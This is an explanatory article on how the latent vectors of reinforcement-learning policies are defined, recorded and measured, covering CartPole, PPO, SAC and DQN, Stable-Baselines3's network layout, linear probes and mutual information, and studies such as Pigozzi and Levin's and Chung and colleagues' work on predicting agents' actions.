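# Analysing the latent representations of reinforcement-learning policies: feature extractors, policy heads and what to measure

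## What are the parts of a trained reinforcement-learning policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in numbers describing the situation and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. The network computes other vectors of numbers between its input and output, and no programmer gave these a meaning. To study what a policy has learned, researchers record one of these vectors, called the latent representation, while the policy runs and look for structure in it.

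### Agent, environment and CartPole

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement-learning textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent and therefore part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are thus part of the environment, and so is the calculation of its reward, even if all of these are inside the robot's casing.

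A standard small example is CartPole, a simulated cart on a frictionless track with a pole balancing on top. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page from a widely used library of environments, gives the rules. At every timestep the agent receives an observation of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The environment returns a new observation and a reward of +1. Each run, called an episode, starts with all four numbers set to random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

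The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, which in CartPole equals the number of steps the episode lasts. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a perfect episode of 500 steps has a discounted return of about 99.3 instead of 500.

A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, with its observations, actions and rewards in order. The terms are used loosely, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, treats trajectory, episode and rollout as synonyms. The tutorial separates a state, which is a complete description of the world, from an observation, which may leave something out. It warns that papers often write s for "state" when the agent receives only an observation. In CartPole the observation is also a complete state, because its four numbers and the push together determine the next four numbers.

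The network's initial weights, the starting positions and the actions the agent tries during training all depend partly on chance. A random seed is the number that initialises the computer's random-number generator. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different networks, so experimenters normally train several. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one moment of training. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) trained every combination of task, algorithm and network with ten different seeds. At regularly spaced checkpoints, they froze the weights and recorded activations over ten test episodes.

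### From observation to action

Pigozzi and Levin write the policy as two functions, one after the other:

z = f(s), a = π(z)

Here s is the observation, f is the feature extractor, z is the latent vector, π is the policy head and a is the action. Most texts use π for the whole policy, not only for the head.

*Policy Networks*, a page in the manual of the reinforcement-learning library Stable Baselines3, includes a small CartPole network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units each, and two outputs. Here, f is the two hidden layers and π is the final step to the outputs, though libraries differ on where they divide the two.

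The example input is the sample starting observation in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, rounded to (0.012, −0.010, 0.023, 0.015). The cart is slightly right of centre and drifting left. The pole leans right by 0.023 radians, or 1.3 degrees, and is slowly tipping further. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the four numbers by its own four weights, adds the products and adds a constant. If a unit has the weights 0.5, 1, 2 and 1 and the constant 0.1, its sum is 0.006 − 0.010 + 0.046 + 0.015 + 0.1 = 0.157. The unit then applies a non-linear rule to the sum to get its activation. Here the rule replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activation is also 0.157.

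A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. The first layer's 32 activations are the inputs to the second layer, whose 32 activations make up z. One can think of z as a point in 32-dimensional space.

To turn that point into an action, the head computes two weighted sums of the 32 numbers, one score for "left" and one for "right". A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 0.2 and 0.6 become probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. The agent samples its action from these probabilities or, as is common in testing, takes the more probable action. The environment returns a new observation, and the network computes a new z. After 500 steps, the rollout contains a latent trajectory, a table of 500 rows and 32 columns.

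Even this toy network has 1,282 adjustable weights and constants. Training changes them to raise the return, and nothing in the procedure assigns a unit to represent "pole angle" or "about to fall".

For larger tasks, the scheme stays mostly the same, but the input and output ends of the network change. A walking robot needs a list of continuous torques, so the head usually outputs the centre of a bell curve for each torque, and the agent samples the torque from that curve. When the observation is an image, the feature extractor begins with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style paper, prints the code of such a network for Atari video games. The network's input is four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Three convolutional layers reduce these to 3,136 numbers, and one more layer reduces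 them to 512, which are the natural choice for z.

### Actor, critic and three training algorithms

Many algorithms train two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates value, which is the return the agent can expect from its current state if it keeps following its current policy. In the Stable Baselines3 example, the critic has the same four inputs as the actor, its own two layers of 32 units, and a single output.

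During training, the algorithm uses the critic's predictions to judge the actor's actions. Suppose the critic predicts a value of 80, the agent pushes right, and the rewards that follow add up to 85. The difference of 5 is an estimate of the action's advantage. Because the push did better than predicted, the algorithm makes it more probable in similar situations. After training, the actor can balance the pole without the critic.

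The actor and critic can share one feature extractor that feeds both heads, or each can have its own. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) calls these designs coupled and decoupled. A coupled agent has one z and a decoupled agent has two, so "the latent representation of the agent" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which design the agent uses.

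Three algorithms produced most of the policies that researchers analyse in this way.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience with the current actor, makes several passes of updates over it, and then collects a new batch. To keep each change to the actor small, PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, typically to the range 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving the ratio further outside this range does not increase the training objective.

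*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC) in full. SAC also has an actor and a critic, but it reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy. Its actor maximises the return plus an entropy bonus, which rewards it for choosing actions more randomly.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which has one output per action. Each output estimates the action's Q-value, which is the return that would follow that action. DQN has no separate policy network. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for a share of random actions during training.

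A DQN for CartPole might output Q-values of 61 for "left" and 64 for "right", and the agent would push right. These values predict future reward, whereas a PPO actor's outputs are preferences between actions. The "policy head" of a DQN can only mean the last layer, which maps z to the Q-values, and z must be useful for both judging and choosing actions.

### Feed-forward and recurrent policies

The networks so far are feed-forward. They process each observation independently, so the same observation always gives the same z. That is enough for ordinary CartPole, but it fails if the observation leaves out information needed to choose the action. Without the two velocities, a pole leaning 3 degrees and falling can give the same observation as one leaning 3 degrees and swinging back up. The right push may differ between the two cases, but a feed-forward policy cannot tell them apart.

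Video games pose the same difficulty. As Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out, a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. One remedy is to feed the network the last four frames together. The remedy that Hausknecht and Stone tested is a recurrent network, which carries a vector called the hidden state, h, from each timestep to the next:

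h at step t = g(z at step t, h at step t − 1), and a = π(h)

Pigozzi and Levin put the memory block g between the feature extractor and the head in their recurrent policies. The simplest version of g, the Elman network, adds the old hidden state to the input and passes the sum through an ordinary layer. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), a collection of memory tests for reinforcement learning, also describes the two versions in common use. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version that carries only one.

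What h must contain depends on what the observations leave out. In CartPole without velocities, a trace of the last position is enough to start with, since velocity is the change from one position to the next. In the CartPole variant of Morad and colleagues, the agent receives the velocities but not the positions, and has to add up velocities over time to work out where the cart and pole are. A pixel version from *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) shows the cart and pole once, at the start, and afterwards only two arrows for their speeds, so h has to hold a running total there too.

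Recurrence also affects how researchers record data. The CartPole example for *Recurrent PPO* in SB3 Contrib, an extension of Stable Baselines3, passes the LSTM's two vectors back in at every step and resets them when an episode begins. Without the reset, the vectors would still carry information from the previous episode. Because the hidden state h depends on the past, it can differ between two moments with identical observations.

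### Covariance, mutual information and the linear probe

A table of 500 rows and 32 columns is hard to interpret by eye, so the usual first step is to find which activations vary together. The variance of an activation is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two activations is positive if they tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if there is no such tendency. For 32 activations, the variances and covariances form a 32-by-32 table called the covariance matrix.

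Principal component analysis finds the direction in which activations vary most, then further directions that each capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. These directions, called principal components, are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each. For example, if two activations differ from their means by (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) over four timesteps, each has a variance of (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5, and their covariance is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4. The eigenvalues are then 9 and 1, so the first component, the diagonal along which both activations rise together, accounts for 90% of the total variance of 10. One number per timestep would describe the data nearly as well as two. Research papers often plot a "latent space" of 32 or 64 dimensions by projecting it onto the first two components. The participation ratio,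 which estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy, is calculated from the same eigenvalues.

Covariance picks up only straight-line relationships. Mutual information is more general: it measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. Garcin and colleagues give the standard definition,

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where the entropy H measures uncertainty. Let X be whether the pole leans left or right, and Y whether a certain unit is on or off. Suppose that in 40% of timesteps the pole leans right and the unit is on, in 40% it leans left and the unit is off, and the two mismatched cases make up 10% each. X and Y on their own each carry 1 bit of uncertainty, like a fair coin. The pair carries 1.72 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.72 = 0.28 bits. A unit that always matched the lean would score 1 bit, and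 an unrelated unit 0. Real activations are continuous, which means that researchers have to estimate the quantity from samples.

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can predict a chosen fact. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network, which take readings without changing it. The researcher records the activations z over many rollouts, labels every timestep with the fact, fits the weights to predict the label, and scores the predictions on rollouts not used for fitting.

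For CartPole, the label might be "the pole is swinging back towards upright". Suppose the probe takes two activations as input and has learned the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −0.5. At a timestep with activations 0.8 and 0.1, its score is 1.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.0, which the logistic function converts to a 73% probability that the pole is swinging back. With activations 0.1 and 0.6, the score is −0.9 and the probability is 29%.

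This label also shows how probes differ from mutual information. The pole is recovering if its angle and angular velocity have opposite signs, so the four observed numbers determine the label. But no weighted sum of those numbers can get every case right, because a positive angular velocity means the pole is recovering when it leans left and falling when it leans right. A feed-forward layer cannot add information that its input lacked, as Alain and Bengio stress, but it can rearrange that information so that a weighted sum is enough. Probes have since become common well beyond image networks, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews their use and known weaknesses in the study of language models.

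## Where do common software libraries divide the feature extractor from the policy head?

Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to decide which layer to record. The formula z = f(s), a = π(z) does not specify the layer, because a network with several layers can be divided at any of them. Reinforcement-learning libraries divide their networks into named parts, mainly so that users can swap one part for another, but not all in the same place. In some libraries, the "feature extractor" contains all the hidden layers, while in Stable-Baselines3 (SB3), which Pigozzi and Levin used, it often has no trainable weights.

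### The four steps in Stable-Baselines3

In Stable Baselines3, "policy" means the object that manages all the networks needed in training, including the critic. This object turns an observation into an action in four steps.

Preprocessing puts the observation into a standard form. Pixel values from 0 to 255 become numbers from 0 to 1, and a category such as "room 3 of 5" becomes the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

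The next component is what SB3 calls the "features extractor". For an image, it is a convolutional network. For a vector, such as CartPole's four numbers, it is a Flatten layer, which arranges the input in a single row without changing any values. If an observation combines a camera image with a list of joint angles, the extractor reduces the image to 256 numbers and joins them with the unchanged angles in one vector.

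The result enters a stack of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before. Users set the number and widths of these layers with the net_arch argument. SB3 automatically adds a final linear layer that turns the stack's output into as many numbers as the task's actions require. In CartPole, these are the scores for "left" and "right".

The names in the code are a better guide to the latent than the word "extractor". In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies*, which defines the networks for PPO, the output of the stack is latent_pi in the actor and latent_vf in the critic. For vector observations, latent_pi is the learned z. A researcher who instead recorded the output of the features extractor in CartPole would get a table of four columns, containing the observations themselves. To add to the confusion, the code calls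 the stack of fully connected layers mlp_extractor. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, another name for a fully connected network.)

The last step differs between algorithms when actions are continuous. In PPO, the linear layer outputs only the centre of the bell curve for each torque. By default, the width of the curve is a separate trainable number that does not depend on the observation. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.sac.policies* shows that SAC has two linear layers that both take latent_pi as input, one for the centre and one for the width. The actor's z therefore affects how random the next action will be in SAC, but not in PPO with default settings. PPO then clips the sampled torque to the permitted range, while SAC squashes it into the range with tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1.

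### Default widths and shared extractors

SB3's defaults depend on the algorithm and the type of observation. Besides PPO, SAC and DQN, the library includes A2C (an older relative of PPO), DDPG and DDPG's successor, TD3. DDPG and TD3 are actor-critic methods for continuous actions, and their actors output a single action instead of a probability distribution.

| Algorithm | Fully connected layers, vector input | Fully connected layers after the image network | Width of z: vector / image | Actor and critic share the extractor? |
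|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, A2C | 64, 64 | none | 64 / 512 | yes |
| DQN | 64, 64 | none | 64 / 512 | has no separate actor |
| SAC | 256, 256 | 256, 256 | 256 / 256 | no |
| TD3, DDPG | 400, 300 | 256, 256 | 300 / 256 | no |

The image network is called the "Nature CNN", after the journal that published the 2015 version of DQN. It is the Atari network described earlier, up to and including the layer of 512 units. PPO and DQN add no hidden layers after it, so its 512 outputs go directly to the final linear layer. In this case, the output of the features extractor is z.

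Stable-Baselines3's documentation and code give different default layer sizes for TD3 with image inputs. According to the guide, TD3 uses the same fully connected layers for images as for vectors, which would mean 400 and 300 units. In *Source code for stable_baselines3.td3.policies*, the default for images is two layers of 256 units. Printing the model's policy object, as the guide suggests, shows the layers in use.

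Custom image networks also make it easy to misidentify the policy head's input. By default, SB3's PPO code omits the fully connected layers only when the extractor is SB3's own Nature CNN class. With any other extractor, it adds the usual two layers of 64. In the guide's example, PPO learns the Atari game Breakout with a custom convolutional network that outputs 128 features. The example does not set net_arch, so the policy head receives 64 numbers, and the 128 features are two layers earlier.

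The last column of the table can also mislead. PPO's actor and critic share the features extractor by default, but with vector observations this is only a Flatten layer, which has no trainable parameters. The fully connected layers are separate. Versions of SB3 before 1.8.0 let users share some of them through net_arch, but this now requires a custom network. A default PPO agent is therefore decoupled in CartPole, in the sense of Garcin and colleagues, with one z for the actor and another for the critic, but on Atari images it is coupled, and latent_pi and latent_vf are the same 512 numbers.

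SAC, TD3 and DDPG give the actor and critic separate feature extractors by default because, according to the guide, this performs best. Users can choose to share one extractor instead. SAC then trains the shared extractor only on the actor's objective, whereas PPO trains its shared extractor on the critic's objective as well.

The critics of SAC and TD3 also differ from PPO's in their input. SB3 concatenates the proposed action with the features before the first fully connected layer, so the critic's latents depend on both the observation and the action. Both algorithms train two critics by default to reduce overestimation of value, so anyone analysing a critic latent has to specify which critic and which action produced it.

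### CartPole, layer by layer

With SB3's defaults, the PPO networks for CartPole are twice as wide as those in the 32-unit example. Their parameters, meaning the weights and constants, number as follows:

| Part | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Features extractor (Flatten) | 0 | 0 |
| First hidden layer, 4 inputs to 64 units | 320 | 320 |
| Second hidden layer, 64 to 64 | 4,160 | 4,160 |
| Final linear layer, 64 to 2 or 64 to 1 | 130 | 65 |
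| Total | 4,610 | 4,545 |

Dividing the actor just before its final layer puts 4,480 of its parameters (97%) in f and 130 in the head. Under SB3's own naming, f has no parameters and the head has all 4,610.

For Atari's Pong, which has six actions, the proportions reverse with the same library and algorithm. The three convolutional layers have 77,984 parameters and the 512-unit layer has 1,606,144, while the actor's final layer has 3,078 and the critic's has 513. SB3's features extractor therefore contains 99.8% of the network's parameters.

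SAC in SB3 handles only continuous actions, so it cannot be used on CartPole. In Pendulum, where the observation is three numbers and the action is one torque, SAC's actor has 67,330 parameters, nearly 15 times as many as PPO's actor in CartPole. Its z has 256 numbers, compared with 64 for PPO, which affects any measure that depends on the number of units.

The activation function also affects the latent z. PPO's fully connected layers use tanh, so each number in z lies between −1 and 1. SAC, TD3 and DQN use ReLU, the rule from the earlier worked example, so their latents have no negative entries and often contain many exact zeros. A difference between a PPO latent and a SAC latent may therefore come from the activation function rather than from what the agents learned.

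Another reason to be careful with checkpoints from the start of training is that SB3 initialises PPO's action layer with weights about 140 times smaller than those of the hidden layers. In an untrained agent, z already varies with the observation, but the small weights keep the two action scores close to zero, so the agent pushes left or right with almost equal probability. Structure in z at that stage comes from the random weights and the inputs, and has hardly any effect on behaviour.

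### Recording the latent during a rollout

The following Python code trains a PPO agent on CartPole for 20,000 steps, plays one episode and stores z at every step:

```python
import gymnasium as gym
import numpy as np
import torch as th
from stable_baselines3 import PPO

model = PPO("MlpPolicy", "CartPole-v1").learn(20_000)
policy = model.policy
policy.set_training_mode(False)

env = gym.make("CartPole-v1")
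obs, _ = env.reset(seed=0)
latents, done = [], False
while not done:
    x, _ = policy.obs_to_tensor(obs)
    with th.no_grad():
        features = policy.extract_features(x)
        z = policy.mlp_extractor.forward_actor(features)
        action = policy.action_net(z).argmax(dim=1).item()
    latents.append(z.squeeze(0).cpu().numpy())
    obs, _, terminated, truncated, _ = env.step(action)
    done = terminated or truncated

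Z = np.stack(latents)
```

In the three lines inside the "no_grad" block, extract_features preprocesses and flattens the observation, forward_actor computes z, and action_net computes the two scores. The code then takes the action with the higher score. An episode of 500 steps gives a table Z with 500 rows and 64 columns. To record the critic's latent as well, one can call forward_critic with the same features.

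For SAC, the corresponding block is the actor's latent_pi. DQN and TD3 have no separate block for this. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.policies* puts the hidden layers and the output layer into a single block, which takes in features and returns Q-values, and TD3's actor has the same design. One can still get z by saving the input to the final linear layer with a hook, a function that PyTorch, the library underneath SB3, runs whenever a chosen layer is used. This works for all the algorithms in the table and for both types of observation, and always gives the last vector before the network computes its action scores, torques or Q-values. Adding the hook after training avoids also saving the batches that the algorithm uses for its updates.

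Recurrent policies can be divided in more than one place. In the recurrent PPO of SB3 Contrib, the LSTM sits between the features extractor and the fully connected layers. With vector observations, the raw numbers go directly into the LSTM, so there is no earlier learned layer to record. The LSTM's hidden state h goes into the fully connected layers, and their output, latent_pi, goes to the head. Both h and latent_pi therefore depend on the past.

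### What "feature extractor" means elsewhere

For vector inputs, SB3 uses the term more narrowly than some other libraries, including its predecessor. In the library that preceded Stable Baselines3, the feature_extraction option could be "cnn" or "mlp", and the recurrent policy for vector inputs had an "MLP feature extraction" of two 64-unit layers before its LSTM. PyTorchRL also lists an MLP among its feature extractors. For the same CartPole network, "the output of the feature extractor" would mean 64 learned features in one of these libraries but the four observed numbers in SB3.

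CleanRL, a collection of algorithms each written in a single file, does not separate the feature extractor from the policy head. Its Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) actor has two layers of 256 units, named fc1 and fc2, followed by one linear layer for the mean of the action and another for the logarithm of its standard deviation. This layout matches SB3's SAC for vector inputs, and z is the output of fc2 after its activation function. CleanRL squashes the log standard deviation into the range −5 to 2, whereas SB3 clips it to between −20 and 2. The smallest possible standard deviation, before either library squashes the action, is therefore about 0.007 in CleanRL and practically zero in SB3.

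RLlib, a library for training across many machines, calls the first part of the network an encoder. The encoder includes the fully connected hidden layers and is followed by separate policy and value heads. For example, if the user asks for hidden layers of 32, 64 and 32 units, the value head takes the output of the last 32-unit layer as its input. The encoder's output therefore corresponds to SB3's latent_pi, at least if the user adds no hidden layers to the heads.

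Sample Factory has three parts before its output layers. An encoder processes the observation, a core holds any recurrent memory, and a decoder can add more fully connected layers. By default, the core is a GRU and the decoder is empty, so the output layers receive the GRU's hidden state. A vector recorded at the input to the output layers therefore includes memory that the encoder's output lacks.

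Image networks with the same standard name can have different layers. MORL-Baselines' *Neural Networks helpers*, from a library for tasks with several kinds of reward, describes a Nature CNN with 512 output features by default, as in SB3. RLHive's *Source code for hive.agents.qnets.atari.nature_atari_dqn* also ends in 512 units and refers to the same Nature paper, but it pads the inputs to the second and third convolutional layers. For 84-by-84-pixel frames, its last convolutional layer therefore outputs 6,400 numbers instead of the usual 3,136.

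*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) uses "feature extractor" in a narrower sense, to mean only the three convolutional layers, with 3,136 outputs. Two fully connected layers of 64 units follow, named FC1 and FC2. In SB3's Nature CNN, the first fully connected layer is also part of the extractor. Norton trained PPO agents on Atari games with both SB3 and Sample Factory.

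Norton's measurements show that the choice of layer can greatly change the number of active units. Norton counted a unit as active if its average activation was above 0.01. In some agents, Norton froze the convolutional layers at their random starting weights and trained only the rest. One such Pong agent had 5 active units out of 64 in FC1 and 54 out of 64 in FC2. A paper that reported only "the number of active units in the 64-dimensional latent" could have given either figure. In three Pong agents with trained convolutional layers, all 64 units were active in both layers, so the choice would not have affected the count.

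### Which layer did Pigozzi and Levin record?

Pigozzi and Levin write that z, the feature extractor's output, has 64 numbers in all their conditions, and that they kept SB3's defaults for the other parameters. They chose 64 after preliminary experiments because it could represent enough without making their estimates of causal emergence too noisy.

SB3's defaults produce a 64-unit latent in only six of the study's twelve cases, which pair each of six tasks with two algorithms. The last hidden layer has 64 units by default when PPO learns any of the five tasks with vector observations, and when DQN learns LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. SAC, the second algorithm for Pendulum and three walking tasks, has a default of 256 units. The sixth task, Crafter, is a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft with image observations. PPO and DQN would both have a 512-unit latent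 there if they used SB3's own image network.

Pigozzi and Levin must therefore have departed from the defaults somewhere. They say they coded the blocks of their architectures in PyTorch, but they don't say which layer they recorded. Two set-ups would fit most of their description.

They may have set the last fully connected layer to 64 units for every algorithm and recorded latent_pi. If so, the policy head would be a single linear layer, or two for SAC, and the results would describe the last hidden layer before the action.

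Alternatively, they may have recorded the 64 outputs of a features extractor they wrote themselves. This would explain the paper's term "feature extractor" and how the width could stay the same with otherwise default settings. But SB3 would then have added its usual layers between z and the action. For SAC in Pendulum, these layers and the outputs have 82,946 parameters, while an extractor with one layer of 64 units would have 256. Most of the actor's learned computation would therefore come after z, and z would probably reflect the observations more than the decisions.

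It is also unclear which vector Pigozzi and Levin recorded for the recurrent policies. They put a GRU on top of the feature extractor and define z as the extractor's output, which suggests that they recorded the vector before the GRU. If so, the data don't include the hidden state h, and the GRU can affect z only indirectly, through the actions it leads to and the way it changes training. If they recorded the GRU's output, the recurrent and feed-forward results describe different kinds of vector. Anyone repeating the measurement has to check the code in their repository, pigozzif/PhiRL.

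### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

For a language model, the observation is the text so far and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model has many layers, each of which computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state (not the recurrent memory h described earlier). The output layer takes the last layer's hidden state at the latest position and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. In PPO, the critic is often a value head, a small layer that computes a single number from the same hidden state, though some developers train a separate network for it. The usual cut is just before the output layer, so z is this last hidden state and the feature extractor is nearly the whole model. The policy head is still large. If z has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the output layer has about 524 million weights, while a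 linear value head has 4,096 and a constant.

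## Why study the latent layer rather than the inputs or the actions?

Observations and actions are easier to record than latents, because both pass between the agent and the environment at every timestep and recording them doesn't require deciding where to divide the network. Pigozzi and Levin still chose the latent because they wanted variables that were few enough to keep their measure of causal emergence computable and not too noisy, that changed enough during an episode to be worth measuring, and that had the same form in every environment and architecture.

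### The three criteria, applied to the alternatives

The six tasks in their study differ widely in what goes into the policy and what comes out:

| Task | Numbers in the observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 number |
| LunarLander | 8 | one of 4 choices |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 4 numbers |
| Walker2D | 17 | 6 numbers |
| Ant | 27 | 8 numbers |
| Crafter | 12,288 (a 64-by-64 colour image) | one of 17 choices |

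The 64-number latent is not an obvious choice on size alone. It is larger than the observation in every task except Crafter, and larger than the action in all six. It was also too large for the calculation, so Pigozzi and Levin had to divide the 64 units into two groups and average each group first.

Actions do poorly on the second criterion, at least in LunarLander and Crafter, where each timestep is recorded as a single action label. A lander that fires no engine for 30 steps produces 30 identical entries. Observations vary much more, but a lot of that variation comes from the environment's physics. In Pendulum, for example, the pole swings whether or not the agent has learned anything.

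Studying the latent layer also lets a researcher feed the same stored observations to an early and a late checkpoint, so that any difference between the two sets of latents must come from training. Pigozzi and Levin instead recorded each checkpoint in its own test episodes, so their latents changed partly because the weights changed and partly because a better agent reaches different states.

The third criterion rules out both the inputs and the actions because they change with the environment. Pigozzi and Levin give the action distribution as their example, and the table shows that observations change even more. The latent layer has 64 units in every environment, but only because the experimenters built the networks that way. Unit 17 in a Pendulum agent has no counterpart in an Ant agent, or even in a second Pendulum agent with a different seed. Equal width therefore allows comparisons only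 of quantities that do not depend on which unit is which, such as the participation ratio.

None of the criteria requires the latent to matter for behaviour, and a policy head can ignore some directions in z altogether.

### What a latent can and cannot contain

In a feed-forward policy, the observation s determines the latent z, and the head computes the action a from z alone. The data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio apply to the layers of a network, sets a limit for any such chain. For any fact Y about the agent's situation,

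I(Y;a) ≤ I(Y;z) ≤ I(Y;s)

where I is mutual information. Each step can lose information about Y, but no step can add any.

A reduced version of CartPole shows what this leaves for the latent to do. Suppose that the pole leans left or right and swings left or right, and that the four combinations are equally likely. Code left as −1 and right as +1. Let z have two ReLU units:

z₁ = ReLU(lean + swing − 1), z₂ = ReLU(−lean − swing − 1)

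The first unit, z₁, is 1 only when the pole is falling to the right, and the second is 1 only when it is falling to the left. Both are 0 when the pole is recovering. The head pushes right if z₁ is 1 and otherwise pushes left.

| | Observation | Latent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about which of the four situations holds | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Information about whether the pole is recovering | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
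| Best a linear probe can do on "recovering" | 3 of 4 cases | 4 of 4 cases | 3 of 4 cases |

The latent has lost half a bit, because it no longer distinguishes the two recovering cases. It has kept all the information about whether the pole is recovering, which can now be computed as a weighted sum (1 − z₁ − z₂). The action has lost most of that information. Studying the latent therefore shows what the network kept and how accessible it is. A researcher who looked only at the inputs or only at the actions would miss how the network rearranged the information.

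Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person on the savannah could recognise the lion in time only from the photograph. They also found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe naming the object in a picture was wrong 99% of the time on the input pixels and 31% on the last block they tested.

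Two later works make the distinction more formal. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) explains why a linear probe's estimate of mutual information can rise from layer to layer while the true value falls. The layers lose information but make what remains easier for the probe to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what the observer can compute. Its example is an intercepted coded message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

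For small control tasks, the true mutual information between s and z is nearly useless as a measure of learning. SB3's default PPO network for CartPole maps four numbers to 64 through tanh units, and for almost any weights, different observations give different latents, so in principle z keeps all the information in s even before training. Random layers can also make information more accessible. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on images of handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% on the input to 2% after the random layers. Finding that information is easier to read from z than from the observation is therefore weak evidence of learning, unless the researcher has also tested an untrained copy of the network.

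### How memory changes the argument

The inequality still holds for a recurrent policy, but the chain begins with the whole history of observations and actions. The hidden state h can therefore contain information that the current observation lacks.

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) studies this in a T-shaped maze. The first observation indicates whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember this until it reaches the junction. Halfway along, the observation no longer shows the direction and the best action is to go right in either case, so only the hidden state h can show whether the agent has remembered.

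Lambrechts and colleagues trained networks with five kinds of memory cell to estimate Q-values. They then estimated the mutual information between the hidden state h and the belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has observed and done. In a corridor of length 50, the 102 states are equally frequent, so the maximum mutual information is 6.67 bits. The best policies reached about 6.5 bits, and no network below 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

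They also added variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. During training, h gradually held less information about these variables and more about the maze. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the optimal policy, so h kept changing after the return had stopped changing. These results come from Q-learning in a few small environments. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results for actor-critic methods but did not test this.

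### Do activations help to predict what an agent will do?

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares two sources of information for predicting what a trained agent will do next. The first is the agent's inner state, meaning the intermediate computations behind its current action. The second is simulation, which involves running the policy for a few steps in a learned model of the environment and observing what it does. The conference slides liken the first to recording an animal's neural activity and the second to putting the animal in an artificial world.

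The test environment was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get a box permanently stuck. Chung and colleagues trained four types of agent for 25 million steps each:

- MuZero searches through possible futures with a learned model of the environment.
- Thinker also has a learned model, but learns for itself how to use it.
- DRC is a recurrent network with no such model, though it performs better when given extra computation, as a planner would.
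- IMPALA is an actor-critic agent that shows no sign of planning.

A separate network then predicted the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. In a second task, it predicted whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. The baseline predictor received only the current state and action.

With 50,000 training examples, access to MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of action prediction from 40% to 87%, and Thinker showed a similar gain. The MuZero result is not evidence about latent vectors, because the "inner state" used here was the most visited sequence in its search, a list of simulated states, actions and rewards that is nearly the answer to the prediction task.

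The activations of DRC and IMPALA are closer to z, and they helped only moderately with actions and not at all with the blue tile. Chung and colleagues suggest that the moderate gain may arise because the activations contain plans, or just because they are an easier form of the current state to learn from, which is the accessibility effect again. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so later work on plans compares probes on activations with probes on the observation.

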